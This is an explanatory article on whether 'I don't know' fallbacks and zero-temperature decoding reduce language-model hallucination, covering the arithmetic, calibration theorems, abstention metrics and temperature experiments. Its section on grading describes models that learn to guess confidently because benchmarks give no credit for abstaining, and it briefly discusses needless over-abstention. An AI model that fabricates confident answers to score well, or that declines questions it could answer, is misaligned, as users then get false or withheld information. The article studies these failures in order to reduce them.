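# Whether an "I don't know" fallback and deterministic decoding prevent hallucinations in language models

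## How a model chooses its words, and what the two guardrails change

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, computing at each step which piece is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their answers are nearly always fluent, but some are wrong. For example, a chatbot may cite a court case that no court ever heard or give a birth date for a person who never lived. Researchers call a plausible statement a hallucination if it is false or if the documents supplied to the model do not support it. A fabrication is a hallucination that gives a specific answer where none exists or none is known, such as that birth date.

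Developers who build on these models often get two pieces of advice. One is to allow or instruct the model to say "I don't know". Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for users of the company's Claude models, lists this technique first and claims that it "can drastically reduce false information". The reasoning is that a model with no acceptable way to decline a question will guess, so giving it one should prevent the guess.

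The other piece of advice is to set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. OpenAI's prompting guide recommends this for most factual uses, and Cohere, another model developer, recommends low temperatures for tasks with a "correct" answer. The reasoning is that a model ordinarily chooses words partly at random, so it sometimes picks an unlikely word, which in a factual answer is often wrong. OpenAI adds in the same passage that randomness is not the same as truthfulness.

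### From scores to text

Models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far (the context), the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative, so a further step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

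Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose someone asks for the birth year of a minor painter, and only three tokens are in the running: "1912" with a score of 2, "1921" with a score of 1 and "1934" with a score of 0. At T = 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5, dividing the scores by T doubles them to 4, 2 and 0, which raises the probability of "1912" to 87%.

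| Temperature | "1912" (score 2) | "1921" (score 1) | "1934" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(Rounding makes two of the rows add up to 101%.)

A program then draws one token according to these probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. Temperature resizes the pieces before the throw. The program adds the drawn token to the context, the network scores the whole vocabulary again, and the loop repeats until the answer is complete. An early draw therefore shapes everything after it. If the program draws "1921", the next sentence may well place the painter's schooldays in the 1930s, because that is what usually follows such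 a date.

The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is exp((z_i − z_j) / T). Lowering the temperature T therefore makes a higher-scoring token more probable relative to a lower-scoring one, but never changes their order.

### Taking the top token every time

Setting T = 0 in the formula would mean dividing by zero. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that software offering a temperature of zero usually treats it as a special case and switches to greedy decoding or something close to it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token.

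Greedy decoding changes which token the program picks, but not what the model has learned. Training fixed the model's parameters, the billions of numbers it uses to compute its scores, and every decoding method starts from those same scores. In the painter example, sampling gives 1912 as the birth year 67% of the time and 1921 24% of the time, while greedy decoding always gives 1912. If the painter was born in 1912, the user now always gets the right answer. If the true year is 1921, the user gets the same wrong year on every attempt.

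Which of those two cases is more common is an empirical question, but the limit follows from the arithmetic. Writing about industrial uses of language models in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) accept that a low temperature makes output more repeatable. They do not count it as a way of reducing hallucination, because it cannot repair associations that are missing, outdated or wrong in the parameters. In their survey, *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) sort the causes of hallucination into those that arise in the training data, in the training process and at the moment of use. Decoding belongs only to the last group. Aboulalaâ makes the more general point that a high probability means a sequence of words is typical of the language, not that it is correct.

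Temperature zero also does not always return "the model's best answer", even if "best" means most probable. Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token at each step, without considering the probability of the whole text. For example, an answer might open with "He", at 60%, or "Born", at 40%, and the most likely continuation might have a probability of 50% after "He" and 90% after "Born". Greedy decoding picks "He" and produces an answer with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. It never reaches the answer that opens with "Born", which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%.

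Cohere's statement that a temperature of zero "will always yield the same output" is true of the formula, but often not of a commercial service. Hydari and Iqbal describe the usual reason. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can shift the scores very slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that shift can change which one is chosen, and the two texts differ from that token onward.

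Developers can no longer set the temperature on some models. According to *Claude Opus 4.7*, AWS's page on an Anthropic model launched in April 2026, that model and those after it do not support the setting, and even before that, a temperature of zero did not guarantee identical responses. AWS suggests guiding the model through the prompt instead. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same removal for Claude 5 Sonnet.

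### False to the world, or false to the document

An answer can be wrong when judged against facts about the world, such as whether the painter was alive in 1915, or against a document the user supplied, such as a contract to summarise or search results to answer from.

Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives examples of two kinds of hallucination that can occur when a model summarizes a document. If an article places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary places it in Rome, the summary contradicts its source, which Gumaan calls an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary of an article about Paris adds that the city is home to Europe's largest rainforest, which the article doesn't mention, the hallucination is extrinsic.

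The rainforest claim fails both standards, but a claim can fail only one. A summary might add that Paris hosted the Olympic Games in 1924, which is true but unsupported if the article does not mention it. A faithful summary of a mistaken report, meanwhile, repeats the mistake. The difference matters a great deal when designing a fallback, because a person or a program can check each claim against a document if there is one. When a model answers a question about the world without a document, it has only the associations in its parameters to rely on, and those are what need checking.

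### Where an "I don't know" can sit

Abstention here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), also uses the word for refusals of harmful requests, which are a separate behaviour with separate causes. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) count a reply as abstention if it expresses any missing knowledge or high uncertainty, or if it points out what is wrong with the question. They do not count a direct answer with no real caveat. Wen and colleagues describe an intermediate case, partial abstention, in which the model says that it cannot answer and then guesses anyway. Anyone scoring a test has to decide whether to count such replies as abstentions.

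The simplest way to add the fallback is to put an instruction in the prompt. Anthropic's sample prompt asks Claude to analyse a report on a possible acquisition and, if the report lacks the necessary information, to say "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this." Wen and colleagues collect other versions, including worked examples of questions that the model should decline and a "None of the above" option in multiple-choice tests. Such an instruction becomes part of the context, so it can raise the scores of the tokens that begin an abstention without changing the model's parameters.

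Even with the instruction, other tokens can be more probable than those that begin "I don't know". Suppose the opening of "I don't know" has a probability of 30% and the token "1912" has 45%. Sampling at temperature 1 will then abstain about three times in ten, while greedy decoding will never abstain. If the two figures were reversed, greedy decoding would always abstain. The two guardrails therefore interact, because the decoding method affects how often the model uses the fallback.

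A fallback can also be a separate check. The model drafts a reply, and another step decides whether to show it to the user or replace it with "I don't know". That step may use a second model to examine the draft, or ask the same model in a fresh conversation whether the draft is certain. It may compute a numerical confidence score and abstain when the score falls below a set threshold. It may also ask the model the same question several times and abstain when the answers disagree. This last check depends on randomness, so setting the temperature to zero disables it, because the answers will nearly always agree whether or not they are right. Anthropic's guide also has a version for documents, in which Claude looks for a quotation to support each claim in its draft and deletes any claim that has none. The model does this itself, under instruction, so this method falls somewhere between a prompt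 and a separate check.

Finally, developers can train a model to say "I don't know". In one method that Wen and colleagues describe, researchers find the questions that the model answers wrongly or with low confidence, replace its answers with "I don't know", and train it further on the result. Other methods reward the model for abstaining rather than answering wrongly. Training is the only form of the fallback that changes the model's parameters, and it is in place before any user writes a prompt.

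### Counting the outcomes

When asked a question, a system with an "I don't know" fallback can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, decline when it would have been right, or decline when it would have been wrong.

| | System answers | System abstains |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer is, or would have been, correct | Right answer | Over-abstention |
| The model's answer is, or would have been, wrong, or no correct answer exists | Wrong answer | Justified abstention |

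The drawback of the fallback is over-abstention, where the model says "I don't know" to a question it would have answered correctly. This is hard to notice because a needless "I don't know" looks modest. Detecting it means finding out what the model would have said, usually by asking again without permission to abstain. Many tests skip that step. For instance, the over-abstention formula in the survey by Wen and colleagues counts every abstention on an answerable question, even if the model would have answered it wrongly, so it gives a higher figure than the stricter definition used here.

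Two measures follow from the table. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers and does not decline. Accuracy on answered questions is the number of right answers divided by the number of answers given. Plain accuracy, the figure on most leaderboards, divides right answers by all questions, and it can hide nearly everything of interest here. Take one model that would get 60 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all, and fit it with three different fallbacks (the numbers are invented):

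| | Right | Wrong | Justified abstention | Over-abstention | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| Well-aimed fallback | 60 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 86% |
| Overcautious fallback | 45 | 5 | 35 | 15 | 50% | 90% |

The top two systems have the same plain accuracy, 60%, but one gives four times as many wrong answers as the other. The overcautious system has the best accuracy on the questions it answers because it gives only 5 wrong answers. Withholding 15 right answers does not help it, since giving them too would have raised that accuracy to 92%. Wen and colleagues list a measure called effective reliability, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the total number of questions. It is 20%, 50% and 40% for the three systems. That ranking assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right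 answer does good, which may be reasonable for a quiz but is surely too lenient for questions about drug dosage.

A fallback is well aimed rather than overcautious if the system can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Part of this is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a system is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The confidence figure can come from the token probabilities or from the model's stated confidence. If the check uses token probabilities, it has to read them before decoding sharpens them. In the painter example, a temperature near zero raises the probability of "1912" from 67% to 100%, but the model's underlying confidence hasn't increased.

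Even perfect calibration does not ensure that a confidence threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. A system that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold below 60% lets through all its answers and a threshold above 60% blocks them all.

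## What the theory predicts

A well-calibrated model can still produce false answers, and for some kinds of fact, calibration makes them unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala proved a first version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it to cover questions and "I don't know" answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which Nature published in revised form as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

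The result concerns base models. A base model is a network that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, where it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant.

### From judging answers to producing them

The proof compares producing a valid answer with judging whether a proposed answer is valid. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model that is bad at judging answers must also be bad at producing them. This helps because judging is a yes-or-no classification problem, and statisticians have long known when classification fails. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the preprint, gives the example of a program that must label pet photographs with each pet's birthday. Improving the program would not help, because birthdays follow no pattern.

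Take all the plausible answers and divide them into a set V of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. The training text is a sample from a larger body of writing that, for the sake of the proof, contains no errors. Now set a test. Half of its items are valid answers, drawn as often as they occur in that larger body, and half are errors drawn evenly from E. Any language model can take the test: it accepts an answer as valid if it gives that answer a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is then

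err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items the model misjudges. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model produces answers above the threshold and how often those answers occur in the larger body of writing.

Both kinds of misjudgment produce the factor of two. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the error's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. If the model rejects valid answers that make up, for example, 30% of the training text, those answers are 15% of the test. A calibrated model also draws 30% of its output from below the threshold. Very little of that 30% can be valid, because there are only |V| valid answers and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

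Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it at 1/365. The model therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets exactly half the test wrong. The valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, and δ is zero because nothing lies above the threshold. The bound is therefore 100% − 0.5%, or 99.5%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

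If the model has learned a birthday perfectly, err_iiv is zero and the bound is negative, so it gives no information.

The inequality also covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts, such as those that occur because a model is poorly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Models of this kind receive the word as a few tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right.

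### The singleton rate

The birthday calculation covers one person whose birthday is missing from the training text. Predicting an overall error rate also requires knowing how often such gaps occur. Nobody can list the missing facts, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the text.

The reasoning is easiest to see by removing something. Say a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthday comes up nowhere else. Delete one mention at random, and there is a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer contains the fact. The next mention that somebody adds should likewise have about a 20% chance of being new. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr, and leave "I don't know" answers out of the count. For arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nothing else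 in the text helps to predict, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Their example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

That figure applies when N is very large. With a billion examples and no miscalibration, the correction terms subtract about one percentage point, leaving 19%. With a million, they subtract more than 12 points, leaving less than 8%. With ten thousand, the bound gives no information.

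The number of people who appear once in the training data indicates how many people are missing from it altogether, and the errors fall on the missing people. The theorem does not imply that models hallucinate about the people who appear once, since a model may memorise all of their birthdays.

The theory also predicts different rates of invention for different kinds of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it produces. But authors and publishers repeat book and article titles on web pages, CVs and indexes, so the singleton rate for titles should be low. The theorem therefore does not explain why models have so often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be poor representation, as with the letters, because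 a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

It is less clear how far the numbers can be trusted. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, distinguishes two claims that readers of Kalai and Vempala may confuse: that a calibrated model must hallucinate, and that its hallucination rate is roughly the share of missing facts. It also notes that the 2023 result needs an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over the unseen facts. Without that assumption, the correction grows with the size of the training text until the bound gives no information. Miao and Kearns tested the relation experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) and found that the exact coefficients varied considerably with model type, capacity and data. They therefore treat it as a qualitative relation between singletons, calibration and hallucination, which seems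 the right way to use it here too.

### Why "I don't know" in the training text is not enough

Everything above depends on δ being small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because a model that gives its above-threshold answers too much or too little total probability could improve its training score by scaling those probabilities down or up. This argument doesn't establish whether finished assistants are calibrated, which has to be measured.

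A model that always outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, which is consistent with the theorem because the model's δ is large. If people answer a kind of question with "I don't know" 10% of the time, this model does so 100% of the time, so its δ is 90%. Such a model is useless as a predictor of text, so pretraining would never produce it.

Putting plenty of honest "I don't know" answers into the training text does not prevent hallucinations. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows why by constructing a perfectly calibrated learner that almost attains the lower bound. The learner memorises every answer it has seen. When asked about a person it has never seen, it abstains exactly as often as writers do on that question, and otherwise picks a date at random. Its abstention rate therefore matches how often people lack the answer,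 which is unrelated to whether the learner lacks it. If writers decline 10% of the time, so does the learner, and nearly all of its other replies are fabrications.

"Calibrated" has a narrower meaning in this theorem than in the advice to abstain below a confidence threshold. In the theorem it means that a model's output matches the frequencies of ordinary text, while the advice requires confidence to match accuracy. A system with excellent confidence estimates could use them to decline every doubtful question, and so produce text quite unlike its training data. Its δ would then be large, and the bound would no longer imply that it must err. Any "I don't know" fallback has to avoid the bound in this way, and Kalai and Vempala similarly describe post-training as giving up calibration to reduce hallucinations.

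### What greedy decoding does to the bound

Greedy decoding also makes δ large, but it doesn't reduce errors. If the model gives one date with certainty for each of the people whose birthdays it has never seen, all its output lies above the threshold. Only one in 365 of those dates is true, so δ is 364/365, or 99.7%. The model still misclassifies half the test. The bound becomes 100% − 0.5% − 99.7%, which is slightly below zero, while the actual error rate remains 99.7%.

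This cancellation occurs whenever decoding is fully deterministic, so the bound is zero or negative whatever the true error rate is. The theorem therefore does not prove that a model at temperature zero must hallucinate, but this is not evidence that it won't.

The supplement proves the birthday case more directly. The model's output cannot depend on a birthday missing from its training data, so the date can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. Any date the model outputs has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, however the model selects it.

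Kalai and colleagues also obtain a bound with no δ for multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer and no option to abstain. Their example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model cannot distinguish the one that needs "her mind" from the one that needs "his mind". It must be wrong at least half the time, even if it always chooses the likelier ending.

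### What greedy decoding buys a calibrated model

Greedy decoding helps when the model has learned something. The following calculation illustrates this but is not a result from the literature. Suppose the model gives each candidate answer i to a question a probability p_i equal to the true chance that the answer is right. Greedy decoding, applied to whole answers, picks the most probable one and is right with probability max p_i. Sampling picks answer i with probability p_i, and that answer is right with probability p_i, so sampling is right with total probability Σ p_i².

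| Probabilities of the candidate answers | Greedy, max p_i | Sampling, Σ p_i² | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 points |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 40% | 34.5% | 5.5 points |
| 365 dates at 1/365 each | 0.27% | 0.27% | none |

Under these assumptions, greedy decoding never does worse than sampling. If the largest probability is m, sampling is right at least m² of the time, so it is wrong at most 1 − m² = (1 − m)(1 + m) of the time. Greedy decoding is wrong 1 − m of the time. Since 1 + m is never more than 2, greedy decoding can at best halve the errors of a calibrated model. It comes close to that in the first row, where errors fall from 18.5% to 10%. In the second row they fall only from 65.5% to 60%, and a user who needs reliable answers would be better off with no answer.

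Real systems apply greedy decoding token by token, so they can miss the most probable whole answer, as in the earlier example of "He" and "Born". This can determine whether a model ever uses the "I don't know" fallback. For an unknown person, the calibrated learner described earlier gives "I don't know" a probability of 10% and spreads the other 90% over 365 dates, so "I don't know" is about 40 times as probable as any single date. A decoder that chose the most probable whole answer would abstain for every unknown person and still give the right date for everyone the learner had memorised. But if every answer with a date begins "The birthday is", those opening words have a probability of 90% and "I" has 10%. Token-by-token greedy decoding then starts with "The birthday is" and has to finish with some date, so it fabricates an answer for every unknown person, whereas sampling would abstain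 10% of the time.

The "I don't know" output also depends on the question having many possible answers. If there were only two, each would have a probability of 45%, and even the whole-answer decoder would choose one of them.

### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a much stronger conclusion with a different argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a language model as a computable function from questions to answers, and the truth as another computable function f. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it differs from f on some question. They ignore how the model is trained and used, including the temperature, so that the result will hold in every case.

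The proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. It applies to any collection of models that a computer program could list one after another, and all existing language models belong to such a collection. The proof lists the models, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then chooses a correct answer to s₀ that differs from h₀'s answer, a correct answer to s₁ that differs from h₁'s, and so on, so every model in the collection is wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question is instead chosen to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The result is weaker for computable models in general. For each model, there is some set of correct answers that it fails to match,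 but the set may have to be different for different models.

The logic is sound, but the proof uses a ground truth built to contradict the models. In the second construction, each model is wrong about all but finitely many questions, whereas real chatbots reliably name the capital of France. Xu and colleagues apply the result to real models, arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. They also give concrete tasks that no fast program can compute, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so any model limited to fast computation fails once n is large enough.

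Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and strengthen it by proving that a single truth can defeat every computable model. But they object that "infinitely many questions" can have a tiny total probability. For example, suppose that a question of k words comes up with probability 1/2^k. A model that fails on every question longer than 20 words fails on infinitely many, yet users would meet a failure about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. Their proof doesn't show that anyone has enough data, but it does mean that the diagonal argument doesn't explain the errors real chatbots make.

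Under the formal definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever f gives some other answer. In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions. Their claim then becomes that a model that answers some questions outside its training data will be wrong in some possible world. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the inevitability argument as a dilemma in which refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness" and answering leads to hallucination. But refusing to answer reduces coverage without producing a falsehood, and that is the tradeoff a user accepts with the fallback.

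Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that answers using a calculator and a fixed database of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, so hallucination is not inevitable, but it answers too little to show that a broadly useful assistant can avoid errors. Xu and colleagues might not object, because they also exempt systems that draw on outside knowledge. The two sides mostly disagree about whether a system that may decline to answer still counts as the general problem solver that the impossibility proof covers.

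### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model's fabrications persist after post-training, which could teach the model to abstain, partly because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with a chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining, even a guess at someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and its scale may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

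Better models would not remove the incentive to guess. OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100% in real use, because nobody can determine the answers to some questions. A model with web search must still either guess or say "I don't know" when the search finds nothing.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold t, and give +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The average score from answering with confidence p is

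p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Multiplying out and cancelling the pt terms leaves p > t. So answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
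| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, as does the Nature version.)

Some school and university entrance exams have used negative marking for years. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, and using this scoring in the main tests. They think a separate hallucination test would do little good if hundreds of other tests still rewarded guesses.

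One test of the theory used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In a simple safeguard, each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. The safeguard reduced the number of wrong answers, but under ordinary grading it also lowered every model's score, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised every score, and GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the safeguard.

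### Objections to the penalty

A model can use the formula to decide when to answer only if it can estimate its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues reply that it need not state a percentage. It only has to answer or abstain appropriately as t changes, and testers can check this by comparing its error rates at different thresholds. OpenAI adds that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori. The example is convincing, but a model that has learned some Māori is a harder case, and there the SimpleQA experiment is discouraging. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question, even though the instructions stated the exact penalty for a mistake.

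Wei Xing, an academic, raises a commercial objection in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. He accepts the mathematics and expects OpenAI's solution to reduce hallucinations, but thinks it would make the user experience worse because people want confident answers to their questions. Xing also argues that estimating confidence takes much more computation than guessing, and that cheaper chips would not close that gap. OpenAI's remark that being calibrated takes far less computation than being accurate is only a partial answer, since a company has to pay for both. The safeguard in the experiment supports Xing's point about computation, because it calls the model three times for each question instead of once. The open rubric partly addresses his concern about user experience, because a user who wants a best guess can ask for one, which sets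 t to zero.

No single value of t suits every question, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues agree that a penalty matched to real harm would be impractical. They argue that in tests the value hardly matters as long as the question states it. It could even be random, because a model that adjusts properly will do well at every threshold. If the threshold is unstated, models that often abstain and models that usually guess each score best under some scoring rule, and no model is best overall. Stating the threshold works well in tests but helps less in ordinary use, where, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely say how confident they want the model to be. The developer then has to choose a threshold for them without knowing how much harm a wrong answer would do.

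## Experiments that vary the temperature

The most direct way to test the advice about temperature is to ask a model the same questions at several settings and count its errors. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, tested nine models this way, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, all of which developers have since replaced. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1.

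### Multiple choice and factual recall

Renze and Guven took multiple-choice problems from ten existing test sets in subjects such as science, law, medicine and mathematics. Each model answered 100 problems ten times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 also answered a larger set of 1,000 problems, and its accuracy did not differ significantly between temperatures (p = 0.40). On the 100-problem set, its accuracy fell quickly at temperatures above 1 and reached zero at about 1.6, by which point its text was incoherent.

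This doesn't rule out an effect of temperature below 1. Most models' accuracy fell slightly as the temperature rose, and a real difference of two or three points could easily go undetected on an exam of 100 problems. Multiple-choice problems also leave little room for fabrication, because the model picks from a list instead of supplying details such as a date or a court case.

The effect was probably so small because the model tended to get a given problem either right or wrong nearly every time, which leaves very little for greedy decoding to change. When Renze and Guven calculated how often a model got each problem right, the results clustered around 0% and 100%.

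Temperature does affect questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, but the changes can cancel. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each, and gives the right answer a probability of 60% on half of them and 40% on the other half. Sampling from these probabilities produces 50 right answers on average, and always choosing the more likely answer also produces 50.

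| | Right at temperature 0 | Right at temperature 1, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, right answer at 60% | 50 | 30 |
| 50 questions, right answer at 40% | 0 | 20 |
| All 100 questions | 50 | 50 |

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model get each question either always right or always wrong, but doesn't change its overall accuracy. Renze and Guven saw this pattern with GPT-3.5 on two of their ten test sets, one of logic puzzles for law school applicants and one of school mathematics. Accuracy on individual problems changed significantly with temperature, while the average stayed about the same.

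The model in the example is overconfident, because it gives its preferred answer a probability of 60% but that answer is right only half the time. A calibrated model would be right on 60 of the 100 questions with greedy decoding and on 52 with sampling. The benefit the theory predicts therefore depends on how well calibrated the model is.

In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci report results that seem to contradict Renze and Guven's. They asked five models short factual questions, without any documents to consult, and raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2. Accuracy fell steadily for every model, and some of the smaller models lost more than 60% of their accuracy.

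Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. For each model and each of three question sets, Fastowski and colleagues kept 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature zero, so accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. In the example above, this rule would keep only the 50 questions in the top row, and accuracy would drop from 100% to 60% even though temperature makes no difference to accuracy across all 100 questions. Half of their temperature range is also above 1, where Renze and Guven found a collapse too.

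Fastowski and colleagues made this selection deliberately, because they wanted to measure how stable a model's correct answers are. They do this partly by finding the temperature at which the model's accuracy on a fact drops below 50%. The design suits that purpose, and it supports part of the usual advice, since a high temperature makes a wrong answer more likely when the model's most probable answer is right. But the experiment leaves out every question where the most probable answer is wrong, and a user doesn't know in advance which questions those are.

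### Questions about things that do not exist

The questions in both experiments had right answers, but a fallback matters most when there is no right answer to give. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested that case in an experiment that covered 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and used 172 billion tokens.

In Roig's test, a program generates documents by filling in templates from a database of invented entities and facts. The correct answer to every question is therefore known, and no model can have seen the documents in training. The model receives about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens of these documents and answers questions about them. Some questions require finding a fact in a single document, and others require combining several documents, for example by counting or adding. The rest test whether the model fabricates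 answers. They are about an entity that appears nowhere in the documents, or a detail that a particular document leaves out, so the right response is to decline to answer.

Roig tested each model eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1). He then recorded which temperature did best for each of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

| Measure | Temperature 0 best | A higher temperature best |
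|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Accuracy on single-document questions | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Accuracy on questions that combine documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
| Least fabrication on the probes | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

The figures in the last row don't support Roig's conclusion that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination "for the majority of models". Zero was one of four settings, so if temperature had no effect and each setting were equally likely to come out best, zero would be best in 22 or 23 of the 90 combinations. It was best in 42. The three higher settings were best in the other 48, an average of 16 each.

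The 47% is also weak evidence for an advantage at temperature zero, because a quarter is probably too low a benchmark. Eight runs at temperature zero give much the same answers, so any good or bad luck in those answers stays in the average. At higher temperatures, the luck varies from run to run and mostly averages out. If the three higher settings end up with almost the same score as a result, temperature zero will usually finish above or below all three, and it will win about half the time by luck alone. A result of 47% is therefore compatible with temperature having no effect on fabrication. The 60% for overall accuracy is somewhat higher than even the one-half benchmark and may reflect a small real advantage, although the 90 combinations include many models more than once and are not independent.

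The size of the differences is more informative than the number of wins. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points, though a few models had gaps of 7 to 9 points. With 200,000 tokens, most gaps were below 2 points. Noise can produce differences of about 2 points even when the temperature is fixed. At temperature zero, Qwen3 235B fabricated answers to 24.0% of the probes on one server and 21.6% on another with the same type of chip.

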